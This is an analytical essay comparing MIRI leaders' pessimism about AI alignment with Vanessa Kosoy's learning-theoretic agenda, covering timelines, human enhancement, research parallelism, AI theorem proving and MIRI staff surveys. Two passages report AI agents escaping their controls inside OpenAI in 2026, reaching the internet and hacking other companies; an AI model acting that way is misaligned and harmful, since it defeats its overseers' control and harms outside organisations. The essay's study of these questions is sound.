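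By Soares's standard, the agenda seems to address the right problem. A regret bound is a claim about how well an algorithm pursues a given goal, which is what he means by aiming. If the bound holds at every level of ability, a sudden gain in ability will not break it. But the existing theorems set aside two of the hardest parts of alignment by assuming that the agent knows its reward function and can never do anything irreversible. Whether the agenda avoids the core difficulties depends on whether Kosoy can remove these assumptions, as she intends to do.

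### Three hundred years without a test

The leaders' most direct challenge to theoretical work appears in the online supplement to the 2025 book. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* grants that humanity could probably solve the problem without much trouble if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But it argues that even three hundred years of work on a theory of intelligence would very likely lead to the wrong answer if nobody could watch an AI become radically smarter a few times and see what happened.

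Scientists usually reach the truth by settling on a wrong theory and then running into evidence they can't ignore. In astronomy, for example, scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, and they largely rejected Copernicus's alternative. The consensus gave way only after Galileo built a telescope and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. With superintelligence, the evidence would be an AI that consumed the planet, and nobody would be left to improve the theory.

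This claim is about whether theory can succeed at all, so giving researchers more time would not address it. Kosoy shares Yudkowsky and Soares's distrust of tests on weak systems as a guide to much stronger ones. She concludes that researchers need a theory, whereas they conclude that researchers would get the theory wrong.

Her program does have some ways to find errors without building anything. A reader used a short counterexample to refute her conjecture about recovering an agent's utility function. The monotonicity principle clashed with ordinary moral judgments, and she replaced it. Also, once a result is proved, any fatal mistake must be in its definitions or assumptions.

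Ptolemy's geometry was sound and predicted the planets' positions fairly well, but he wrongly assumed that the Earth stood still. An alignment theorem could likewise be valid but rest on a false assumption about human values or about the machine that engineers had built. Researchers could test some of these assumptions on people or on weaker systems, but they could not test an assumption about what happens once an AI far exceeds its designers. Until Kosoy has at least a draft of the theorem, nobody can say how many of its assumptions would be untestable.

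### Enhancing human intelligence first

Yudkowsky and Soares go beyond MIRI's official strategy and think people should enhance human intelligence before they attempt alignment. A footnote to Bourgon's update gives the example of uploading, which means running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer.

Soares had also proposed human enhancement because regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to end a moratorium. MIRI thinks a moratorium should end at some point, since it would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Soares argued that enhancing people carries much lower risks and makes it much clearer what counts as success. It could also bring many of the near-term benefits people hope to get from aligned AI.

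Yudkowsky put the case more starkly in a Twitter post, which a reader copied into the comments under MIRI's update. He no longer believed that present civilization would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. "You'd need intelligence augmentation first," he wrote. He blamed institutions as well as individual minds, saying that civilization and its academic bureaucracy could not tell real alignment work from bogus work.

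If he is right, the longer timeline Kosoy forecasts does not help her, and that forecast is her only reason for being less pessimistic than others in MIRI. His complaint about institutions applies less to her work than to most alignment research, since mathematicians can check a proof, but they can't check in the same way whether a definition captures what people mean by an agent or by someone's values. When Matolcsi and Kosoy argued about the agent that touches a hot stove, they did not dispute the proofs but disagreed about how much the guarantee was worth.

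Readers of the update doubted that enhancement could come soon enough. One argued that selecting embryos would take decades or generations, and that neither gene editing nor uploading would work within the next few decades. Another replied that scientists already knew enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, though the gain in adults would probably be much smaller. A child born from such an embryo would still need about 20 years to grow up and train as a researcher. By the leaders' forecasts, that is too long unless governments stop AI development first.

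Uploading could be faster, but it has its own dangers. One commenter objected that whoever owned the server would have absolute power over the person running on it. Another thought that after thousands of subjective years and many upgrades, an upload would itself be a dangerous superintelligence. When someone asked whether MIRI would support exploratory work on enhancement, the answer was that it would probably make more sense for MIRI to encourage others to do the work than to do it itself.

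### Are the leaders overconfident?

Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, thought its leaders had once been too confident that they could quickly solve both AI capabilities and alignment, and were now probably too confident that alignment was out of reach. He doubted that anyone could be so certain about the difficulty this far ahead of time, and MIRI's writings had not persuaded him otherwise.

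He was still pessimistic. He put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about one half, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeded at about one half as well, for a total of roughly 75 percent. He counted losing most of the future's potential value as doom, as well as extinction. He thought this risk was more than enough to justify something like a pause. MIRI could therefore have argued for a halt without claiming to know that alignment research would fail. He also feared that if there was apparent progress in the next few years, real or not, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed to warn about anything else.

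The commenter orthonormal answered that MIRI was right to report what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. Someone replying for MIRI agreed that "insofar as we make bad predictions, we should get penalized for it", and wrote that real, major progress on alignment would be a reason to be less confident in a shutdown. They added that Soares regarded alignment as a normal scientific problem, so a breakthrough might surprise him less than it would Yudkowsky. Some others at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares. But the respondent was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and would be much less keen on government intervention without that premise.

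This is a fair defense of MIRI's honesty, but it doesn't show that the leaders' confidence is justified. Another reader raised a more useful objection to that confidence. This reader thought it possible that people could solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, many of them using the same basic concepts. So few failures, from such similar approaches, were weak evidence that the problem was hopeless.

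A calculation supports the reader. Suppose that each original attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, independently of the others. Fifteen attempts will all fail 46 percent of the time, so 15 failures would be unremarkable, and another 15 attempts would have a better than even chance of producing a success. If the first 15 shared a mistaken assumption, their failure is even weaker evidence about an attempt that does not share it. The record does count against the idea that alignment is easy, because with a 20 percent chance per attempt, 15 failures would happen less than 4 percent of the time, but it cannot show whether the chance is 5 percent or practically zero.

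The reader also argued that scientific progress can be sudden. In the late nineteenth century, physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to absolute rest. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the final step, which Einstein took in 1905. Newton and Darwin also changed their fields abruptly. A field can therefore look stuck until shortly before someone finds the right concepts. One person replied that this was a great comment and was sympathetic to most of it.

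These examples are weaker evidence about alignment than they seem, because people remember the problems that were solved suddenly better than the ones that weren't. Einstein, Newton and Darwin also had many observations to draw on, such as measurements of light, records of planetary motion and collections of species. Nobody has comparable observations of minds much smarter than people, a gap the book's supplement emphasizes. Still, the examples show that slow visible progress is poor evidence about when a conceptual breakthrough will come, and MIRI's leaders base much of their case on slow progress.

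Some researchers have since become far more optimistic than these critics. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple is a program director at ARIA, the British agency that helped fund Kosoy and Pathak's paper. He cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

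The events of 2026 make it hard to be confident that current strategies are enough. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents escaped their controls inside OpenAI in May, quickly reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. These failures support the MIRI leaders' low opinion of present methods, but they are not evidence about Kosoy's theory, which no one has used to build anything. Her case would not benefit if Garriga-Alonso's optimism proved correct either, because the world would then have little need for her theorem.

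## Whether the two positions contradict each other

In April 2023, Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that her agenda would lead to a solution, but she wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that it was much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time. MIRI's leaders say that no solution will. These claims are compatible, because the chance of success in time is the product of two numbers:

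(chance that the agenda would eventually succeed) × (chance that, if so, it finishes before dangerous AI arrives)

Kosoy is optimistic that the agenda would work given enough time, while the pessimism of MIRI's leaders is mainly about whether it will have enough time. Suppose both sides put the chance that it would work given enough time at 60 percent, and the leaders put the chance that it will have enough time at 5 percent (these figures are invented). The leaders would then give the agenda a 3 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe without contradicting Kosoy.

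Someone who expects to run out of time can still have a good reason to want slow research. Soares guessed that theoretical work on agents would fail, but still wanted more people to do it. He thought that if humanity's future went well, it would probably be mainly because of major progress on alignment over the coming years and decades. His median forecast did not allow decades for this work, but he expected more time in the futures that went well.

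Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that dangerous AI is 10 years away and a 10 percent chance that it is 30 years away. A project that needs 25 years can make a difference only in the second case, so its value depends on how much it would help there. A pessimist can therefore expect such a project to fail and still think it worth doing.

This reasoning reconciles the two forecasts about the agenda, but Kosoy and MIRI's leaders also disagree about how much time is left, how people should use it, and how much faster a larger team could work.

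### Kosoy's forecast

In December 2023 Kosoy told Petillo that her main concern was future AI causing human extinction or a catastrophe on a similar scale, and that the current path was leading to disaster. She called OpenAI and the other leading companies "wildly overconfident" about their ability to solve problems as they came up.

Kosoy thought it "a little extreme" to expect general AI within ten years, and multiple decades seemed more realistic to her for the kind that threatens everyone. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (December 27, 2023), she explained that her theoretical work had led her to several key properties that human learning seems to have and the best AI systems of the time lacked. She expected each to require a qualitative advance, not just a larger version of an existing system. Outsiders can't easily check this forecast, partly because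 she avoids speculating in public about what would make AI more powerful.

The same review contains a model in which the time left can shrink very suddenly. Christiano had described AI progress as a curve whose speed of growth is proportional to the square of its current level:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = 1/(k(c − t))

The curve is smooth, but it rises to infinity at time c. Kosoy suggested using the higher of two such curves. One represents AI that helps with AI research in ordinary ways, such as by providing better tools, and the other represents AI designed to be good at improving itself.

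Suppose the first curve has k = 1 and c = 30 years, and the second has k = 5 and c = 14 (these numbers are also invented). The second starts lower and catches up in year 10. Until then, anyone extrapolating from visible progress expects the explosion in year 30. In year 10, the level of AI starts growing five times as fast, without a jump in the level itself, and the time left until the explosion falls from 20 years to 4. If Kosoy's model is right, a reasonable forecast of multiple decades could become badly wrong within a year.

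She also told Petillo that obvious evidence of danger would be AI systems going completely out of control, breaking out of confinement, hacking computers and copying themselves to other machines. She expected these only "very, very, very close" to the point where it was too late. In 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's controls and hacked other companies. That matches part of her description, so by her own standard it is evidence against having multiple decades left.

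If her forecast is wrong, she loses much of her reason for hope, but perhaps not all of it. She told Petillo that having more time was the only thing that made her less pessimistic than other people in MIRI. But in the review, published the same month, she gave two reasons for being more optimistic than Yudkowsky: her longer timelines and her optimism about her own research. The second reason would still hold if she adopted Yudkowsky's timeline, though it would give her much less hope, because she would have so little time to finish the work.

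### What to do with more time

Kosoy's review grouped Yudkowsky with researchers who put more value on solving problems on paper before they show up in real systems. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he did not think paper solutions would work either. He thought that guessing the answer was "still impossibly hard", even with the help of some safe attempts on weak systems. His message to humanity was "back off and augment", meaning that people should raise human intelligence first, and not "back off and solve it with a clever theory".

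Asked how the augmented people would solve the problem, Yudkowsky answered that they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting unreliable things to work. He had guesses, but thought that any group that still needed his hints should augment itself further. Another reader found this coy, and it does make his position hard to assess, because he describes the kind of people who could solve alignment but not what they would do.

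His reply directly contradicts Kosoy's optimism, because he thinks people as they are now cannot do what she is trying to do, however long they have. They disagree partly about how far mathematics can go without observations. Kosoy told Petillo that algorithms are mathematical objects, so people can study them without data, whereas a physicist without data is stuck. She also wanted experiments, but thought it very plausible that mathematics alone could answer all the questions, given existing knowledge of physics and other sciences. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book presents nearly the opposite view, that even centuries of theory would probably go wrong without a chance to watch an AI become radically smarter.

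On December 31, 2023, four days after her review, Kosoy explained her doubts about Yudkowsky's plan in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*. She thought that greatly increasing adults' intelligence was harder than aligning AI, and she was not sure that anyone had a serious plan for it. Genetic methods looked more feasible to her but too slow. She also compared the human brain to a giant, undocumented mess of computer code. Changes that made people much more intelligent might also alter their values, and those people would have a reason to hide it. Still, she believed the plan had the advantage of not making AI more capable, so she thought it might make sense to pursue it alongside her own.

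Kosoy's own plan begins with stopping all other work on AI capabilities as far as possible. Researchers would then develop the theory until they could propose adequate alignment methods with high confidence, putting off the results most useful for building powerful AI for as long as they could. Next, they would run tests that would do little harm if the theory were wrong. If a test revealed a problem, they would go back to the theory. Otherwise they would try more ambitious tests, until they were ready to deploy an AI that protects people from unaligned AI. She thought the main risk to the plan was that someone would build unaligned AI before the plan was complete.

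She therefore agrees with MIRI's leaders that a halt is needed. "Let's stop advancing AI capabilities and think long and hard first," she wrote in the review. She also agrees that the halt should not last forever, because that would give up enormous value. But when Petillo asked about MIRI's move into policy, she replied that regulation could only buy time, which raised the question "buying us time for what?" She would use the time to work on theory, whereas Yudkowsky would use it to make people smarter.

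Kosoy and Yudkowsky also have different ideas of how an aligned AI would end the danger. Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for a decisive step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His best-known example is melting all GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. Kosoy thinks the term carries too many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments, so she prefers "AI defense system", which leaves open how the protection would work.

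The difference in wording reflects a technical difference. Yudkowsky's example assumes an AI that accepts correction from people, whereas Kosoy thinks it is more promising to have the AI learn its user's values and act on them. The AI she has in mind needs much more knowledge of human values than one that carries out a single limited task, so her optimism does not come from settling for an easier goal.

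Soares raises a different problem with buying time for theory. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he writes that the prospects for alignment seem "quite dim" without a science of artificial minds, but that such a science would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. Kosoy accepts that others could misuse theoretical results, but she thinks the danger is greater with capabilities found by trial and error, because only some theoretical results are useful for building powerful AI, and someone would usually still have to turn them into a working system. Soares is more comfortable with theoretical work on agents than with most alignment research, partly because the people doing it are not publishing record-breaking machine learning results. So he and Kosoy disagree less on this point than the quotation suggests.

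### Whether more researchers would shorten the work

Whatever the deadline is, Kosoy's chance of meeting it depends on how much faster a larger group could work. Soares has argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. He observed that researchers with enough vision to lead usually set off in a new direction. As examples, he said that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programs did not help each other, that adding John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, did not speed up either one, and that Kosoy's work did not overlap with the others'.

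He agreed that a leader may find one or two close collaborators, as Kosoy had found Appel, and that these and good support staff might double the leader's pace. But he had tried several ways of getting people who could each lead research to pursue one direction together, and failed. He thought this was because there are many possible approaches and few people with the intuition to pursue any one of them. If every approach would work but take 30 years, starting more of them would not produce a solution any sooner.

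One reader pointed out that more attempts can help even if they do not build on one another. If a few approaches are vastly better than the rest, a larger sample is likely to contain a better one. In a simulation the reader had run, the value of the best attempt rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But the reader granted that this does not help with timing if every approach needs a minimum number of years.

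Kosoy's claim that her agenda is an exception does not quite contradict Soares's observation. He was writing about people who choose a direction, whereas she wants people to solve problems in a direction she has already chosen. A mathematician can do that work, such as proving a regret bound, without a vision of how to solve alignment.

Soares also argues that some work takes a certain number of years no matter how many people are available, because it cannot begin until other work is complete. This is harder for Kosoy to answer. He thinks the clearest example is work that requires a theoretical understanding of minds, because researchers may have to build on slightly wrong concepts before anyone can see how to replace them, and sometimes the replacement has to wait for a new generation. A reader who agreed estimated that major new fields usually need at least 30 to 40 years to mature, which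 would leave alignment with another 25 to 35. This is a rule of thumb, but a wait that long might fit within Kosoy's forecast and would not fit within the leaders'.

An invented example shows how much depends on the sequential part. Suppose that a research program needs 100 researcher-years of work, and that 20 of these are strictly sequential, so that only one person at a time can make progress on them. The team does the sequential work first and then divides the rest equally. With N researchers, the program takes

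20 + 80/N years

If all the work can proceed in parallel, it takes 100/N years.

| Researchers | Years needed if 20 are sequential | Years needed if all the work is parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 36 | 20 |
| 50 | 21.6 | 2 |
| 500 | 20.2 | 0.2 |

Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law. If dangerous AI is 10 years away, 10 researchers are enough when all the work can be done in parallel, but no number of researchers is enough when 20 years of the work must be done in sequence. If dangerous AI is 30 years away, even the partly sequential program needs only 8 researchers. Recruiting therefore makes the most difference when the time available is somewhat longer than the longest chain of sequential steps takes.

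Soares used invented numbers to make a similar point about deadlines. In his example, alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four separate pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If general AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work.

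Nobody has measured how much of Kosoy's agenda is sequential, and it has included both sequential and parallel work. When she spoke to Petillo, she was about to publish a paper on her bandit problems. Her collaborator Gergely Szucs was using infra-Bayesian physicalism at the same time to develop a new interpretation of quantum mechanics, and neither project had to wait for the other.

Other work did have to wait for earlier results. Kosoy published the physicalist framework on November 30, 2021, but did not propose a way to remove its monotonicity requirement until 2024. No one can prove a regret bound for a physicalist agent until someone defines regret for it. More people could shorten the stages of her plan, but they could not complete a later stage without the definitions from an earlier one.

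Kosoy told Petillo that the theory might help before the whole plan is finished. She said engineers often design neural-network methods by analogy with simpler algorithms that theorists understand. Deep Q-learning, for example, is modeled on Q-learning, which has a mathematical theory behind it. Engineers might similarly base a practical AI on a toy model that researchers had proved to be aligned, though the guarantee would not extend to the practical AI. Kosoy also argues that failing to understand an important aspect of agency is likely to be fatal, which is a reason not to rely on this shortcut.

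Kosoy has tried several times to recruit people. Her author page, *Vanessa Kosoy*, lists a job advertisement for a mathematician in April 2022, a prize for work on the agenda that September, a place for students in a training program in October 2023 and a proposal for a mentoring program in February 2025. She told Petillo that the main bottleneck was a shortage of theorists. Yet when CORAL published its undated request for funding, it was hoping to hire only its third researcher. The agenda has never had a team large enough to show whether Kosoy or Soares is right about stacking, but a funder could find out by hiring ten mathematicians for a few years.

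How much work can be done in parallel also depends on the tools available. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a 2026 essay by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times, and extra staff cannot eliminate these steps. But with an accurate simulator of the production line, they could run many tests at once.

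Once two mathematicians agree on an exact definition, such as that of a credal set, one can use the other's theorems without repeating the work behind them. This supports Kosoy's claim that many people could work at once on the problems she has stated exactly, but it does not help with the problems she can state only informally.

### AI that proves theorems

AI systems could now do some of the work that Kosoy has lacked people to do. In June 2026 the founders of Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, gave the example of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which an AI model had disproved. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

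Kosoy's agenda has many open problems in neighboring areas of theory, and an AI system has already contributed to it by improving the regret bound in her paper with Pathak. A reviewer of her 2023 statement complained that people talk about automating alignment research without thinking hard about what the automated researchers should do, and suggested that solving the problems Kosoy had described might be one of their main tasks. Another commenter liked the agenda but thought safety work based on AIXI was overrated compared with other agendas that rely on automated research.

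Resolution is the largest attempt to combine theory with automation. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced it in *Sequent* on June 10, 2026. Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a research group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that they renamed the organization from Sequent because a startup was already using that name. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) reports that $108 million is a base grant and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs.

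Resolution argues that theory makes automated research easier to trust. An AI can produce results faster than people can judge them, so researchers need a way to tell real progress from apparent progress. Proofs and experiments are separate checks, and research that passes both is less likely to be wrong. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they expect their own proofs to be about simplified models, so they will still need experiments.

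The founders' plan also accounts for the kind of delay that worries Soares. If separate organizations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have time for just six exchanges. The founders therefore want researchers with different approaches to work in one organization and talk regularly.

Resolution is not a test of Kosoy's agenda. It is interested in agent foundations, among other subjects, but it expects to apply some of the ideas to existing language models. It also aims for less than she does. It wants to prove, under assumptions about the training process, that the chance of unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low with enough training time, data and similar quantities. It does not aim to prove this for neural networks. Kosoy also wants her bounds to show how much experience is enough.

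The AI that refuted Erdős's conjecture was working on an exactly stated problem, so mathematicians could recognize a solution. Resolution's founders attribute the recent successes on Erdős's problems to running AI autonomously on a large set of well-defined problems. Researchers on Kosoy's agenda often lack such exact statements. Some of their problems are well defined, such as closing the gap between the upper and lower limits on regret, or finding efficient learners for more kinds of hypotheses. Others, such as the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, still lack exact definitions, so an AI has no precise statement to prove.

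Resolution's founders acknowledge this difficulty. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and in June 2026 they thought that AI models' judgment about this was not yet as good as that of the best human researchers. Models are improving quickly, so this may soon change. But a bad definition can be hard to detect, because every theorem about it may be correct.

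An AI that proves theorems can still help people choose definitions by working out what each one implies. A reader found a counterexample to Kosoy's conjecture about recovering utility functions, and an AI might have found it within minutes of her writing the conjecture down. It could also have shown early on that the monotonicity principle implies that adding a world full of suffering is never bad. People would still have had to decide that this was unacceptable and think of a better principle. AI can therefore reduce the time researchers spend on bad definitions more easily than it can supply good ones.

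The same progress also reduces the time available. Resolution's founders, who describe the situation as a "race between rigor and danger", think superintelligence may arrive within the next few years and are not confident that automated research will work in time.

The invented program of 100 researcher-years shows how a faster program can still lose this race. With 50 researchers it takes 21.6 years, which is just fast enough if dangerous AI is 22 years away. Now suppose that AI makes all the parallel work ten times as fast, along with half of the sequential work, the half that consists of proofs. The other half consists of finding definitions and takes as long as before. The program now needs

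10 + 10/10 + (80/50)/10 = 11.2 years

The team saves more than ten years. But it will still finish too late if the same advances in AI mean that dangerous systems are only 10 years away. Increasing the team from 50 to 500 people would save less than two months, because almost all the remaining time goes into the sequential work. If AI also halved the time needed to find definitions, the team of 50 would finish in about six years.

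## What polls and staff remarks show about disagreement inside MIRI

Most of MIRI's published pessimism comes from Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon. The record of other staff members' views consists of only one poll, five survey answers, a signed footnote and scattered remarks in online discussions.

### A poll about timelines

In the fall of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on how soon general AI would arrive, using the definition from a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The median answer was 9 years, the mean was 14.6, and one researcher answered 52.

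MIRI gave these figures in a footnote to Bourgon's 2024 update, without saying how many people answered. If 10 people answered, the other 9 averaged 10.4 years, and the mean was high mostly because of the outlier. If 20 answered, the other 19 averaged 12.6 years, so some of them must also have expected to wait well over a decade.

MIRI's researchers once expected general AI to take longer. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported "no consensus among MIRI researchers" about timelines, and a combined estimate with a medium-to-high probability that general AI would not exist by 2035. Six years later, most of those polled expected it by about 2033.

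MIRI did not ask respondents whether anyone would solve alignment before general AI arrived. A researcher who expects general AI in 9 years might think alignment will take 5 years or 50. The respondent who answered 52 years may have been no more hopeful than the rest, since Yudkowsky doubted that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough. Kosoy, who expected multiple decades, would have been an outlier too, but the footnote doesn't identify that respondent or indicate whether MIRI polled her.

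### Five answers about the risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a short survey about existential risk from AI to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Through go-betweens, he also reached researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and two academic groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. About 117 people received the survey and 44 (38 percent) replied, according to Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021).

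Both questions were about the probability that the future will be drastically less good than it could have been. The first was about this happening because humanity did not do enough technical safety research, and the second was about it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. Twenty-seven respondents named their employer.

| Respondents | Too little research: mean, median | AI not doing what people wanted: mean, median |
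|---|---|---|
| All 44 | 30%, 20% | 40%, 30% |
| 5 who named MIRI | 70%, 80% | 80%, 70% |
| 22 who named another employer | 19%, 10% | 28%, 26% |

In the first question, Bensinger asked people to compare the real future with one in which humanity had made a huge effort, such as 10,000 top researchers working for 200 years before general AI arrived. Someone who answers 80 percent therefore thinks that humanity will probably fail and that enough research would have prevented the failure. So the typical MIRI respondent seems to have been pessimistic about finding a solution in time but fairly optimistic that one was reachable. That optimism is hard to reconcile with the claim, in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, that even three hundred years of untested theory would probably go wrong. However, respondents did not all read the question the same way, and one wrote that they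 had imagined a less than ideal effort.

The five also disagreed with one another more than the averages suggest. On the second question their median was 70 percent, so at least three of them answered 70 or lower. For the mean to reach 80, the top two answers must have averaged at least 95 percent. Someone at 95 percent thinks a bad outcome is 19 times as likely as a good one, while someone at 70 percent thinks it is only a little over twice as likely. On the first question, by the same kind of arithmetic, the lowest answer was 55 percent at most. But no one in this group gave less than 60 percent on the second question, more than double the average among people who worked elsewhere. (These limits assume that the published averages are not rounded.)

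Of the 17 people at MIRI who received the survey, 12 either did not reply or did not name their employer. If those 12 thought like the respondents from other organizations, the average for all 17 on the second question would be about 43 percent instead of 80. Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and that some might have leaned toward high answers because they knew he thought the risk was high.

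Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at MIRI and four other organizations would put the chance of a disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10 percent. In the survey, only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group did so, or 58 percent. He thought the field had changed since 2017, but also that the result cast some doubt on his original claim. He may have overestimated how widely other researchers shared MIRI's worries.

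### Dissent in footnotes and comments

Lisa Thiergart signed the clearest dissent, a footnote to Bourgon's update. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation. But she thought MIRI's comparative advantage over the medium to long term was research, and she wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on it and hire more empirical researchers.

Much of the research she had in mind would help regulators, for instance by working out how to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. She thought MIRI could also use its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for this purpose. Over the next one to three years, she expected influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus about the risks to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation. She disagreed with Bourgon about how MIRI should use its staff, but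 did not say that anyone would solve alignment in time.

Another footnote to the update says that people at MIRI "have different levels of hope" about whether technical research will have time to bear fruit, but it describes only the views of Soares and Yudkowsky. A comment under the update says that some of their colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares, but gives no names or numbers. In a separate discussion, a critic of MIRI's pessimism pointed out that Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, thought it possible to align AI built with roughly current methods.

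In a 2023 online argument about whether MIRI had given up, one person suggested that it had at least temporarily stopped pursuing technical research agendas. Someone replying for MIRI said this was false, but that Soares and Yudkowsky did not see a technical agenda promising enough for them to want to work on it themselves or make it the organization's overriding priority. According to the reply, both would have said in 2020 that they spent hours every day on technical research, but by 2023 neither would.

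MIRI's agent foundations research had continued throughout, despite some disruption, and three people were working full-time on a part of the 2017 program that was still active. The person replying for MIRI believed that other researchers there were more optimistic than the two leaders about some of this work. That would help explain why they continued, but people can also keep working on a project they expect to fail if they know of nothing better.

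### Kwa's suspicion

Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, suspected that its pessimism on many separate questions had a common source. He noticed that Soares, Yudkowsky and probably others at MIRI were more pessimistic than the average alignment researcher about whether easy alignment methods would work, how suddenly AI would improve, how well civilization would respond and how usefully the field could expand. They were also more pessimistic about what he called morality, meaning how complicated human values are and how closely an AI must match them for the future to go well. He granted that some of these views followed from MIRI's technical models and that MIRI was not more pessimistic about everything, but he still found the pattern "awfully suspicious".

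Kwa offered three explanations. MIRI's "optimism dial" might be set too low, everyone else's might be set too high (as Yudkowsky had often said), or the views might share another source Kwa did not know about.

If the five questions were unrelated, and a person were equally likely to fall on either side of the average for each, the chance of being on the pessimistic side of all five would be 1 in 32. In a field of 320 people, about ten would be there by luck, and they would have more reason than most to join an organization that warns about extinction. The questions are related, which makes pessimism on all five more likely. For example, if AI improves very suddenly, governments have less time to respond and researchers have less time to fix a simple method that fails.

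One person who replied thought MIRI was too pessimistic and overestimated both the chance of a very sudden takeoff and the need for a dramatic act such as destroying the world's GPUs. This reader attributed the error to people learning from fiction that heroes solve problems. Another thought MIRI had in the past been dangerously optimistic about how closely an AI would need to match human values. Soares's view of alignment as a normal scientific problem also does not fit the idea that MIRI is pessimistic about everything.

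A third reader asked for evidence that the pessimism was badly calibrated, such as predictions that had turned out wrong. In 2017, MIRI published a small set of relevant forecasts, comparing its progress in five research areas in 2015 and 2016 with what it had predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five of the ten predictions were exactly right, two were too low and three were too high. All three that were too high concerned error tolerance or value specification, the areas most directly about getting an AI to do what people want. These forecasts are weak evidence about predictions of extinction, because MIRI graded its own work and made them before its leaders lost hope in 2020, but they show no general habit of underestimating its progress.

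Misreading critics could also make someone pessimistic about many questions at once, because objections on every subject would look weaker than they are. Bensinger published part of a conversation in which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris told him he had badly misdescribed one critic's views. Shlegeris first suspected dishonesty or sloppiness, then concluded that Bensinger was genuinely confused. One disputed reading by one employee cannot show that MIRI as a whole habitually misreads its critics.

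### Why MIRI appears united

Staff might appear to agree with their leaders for several reasons, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Staff feel pressure to conform | They express more doubt in anonymous polls or after they leave |
| MIRI attracts like-minded people | New staff already agree with the leaders when they join |
| Staff have seen the same evidence | Outsiders who study that evidence come to agree too |
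| Leaders write the public texts | Staff readily disagree when someone asks them |

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, is the best direct evidence of pressure not to disagree. It is a written dialogue that several of Kwa's teammates joined. Soares mentored the team loosely, meeting them for about four hours a day, one week in six. Kwa wrote that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood him or taken a mistaken approach, and that this "conditioned us to express less disagreement with him". Kwa had disagreements he was too afraid to raise.

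His teammate Peter Barnett also found the conversations uncomfortable. Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, described a strongly positive experience. He thought Soares had done a good job given his goals, although communication problems had roughly halved the project's speed. Soares replied that he had been reluctant to give the team much of his attention and had agreed to mentor them occasionally at the request of another member, Vivek Hebbar. He thought this explained many of the problems.

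If there was pressure to agree, it did not produce lasting agreement. By the end of the project, Kwa was less than 80 percent confident that Soares's theory of the sharp left turn was basically true. Soares, their mentor, was more optimistic than Kwa about the difficulty of alignment. He claimed it was about as hard as problems science had already solved, which Kwa rejected because he thought some problems are vastly harder than others. Kwa wanted to move to more tractable problems, while Gillen wanted to stay with the vague conceptual ones. Barnett was trying to decide whether the technical work was too hard and people should work on communication and politics instead. These were a few inexperienced researchers with one mentor, so their experience may not have been typical of MIRI.

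People can also keep quiet when nobody pressures them. One researcher whom MIRI had funded later called its extreme pessimism unwarranted overconfidence and said MIRI had suffered from being something of an echo chamber. The researcher had mostly not felt comfortable saying so while on MIRI's payroll, although MIRI had never discouraged it. Other funded researchers may have felt the same way, but outsiders can't tell how many did.

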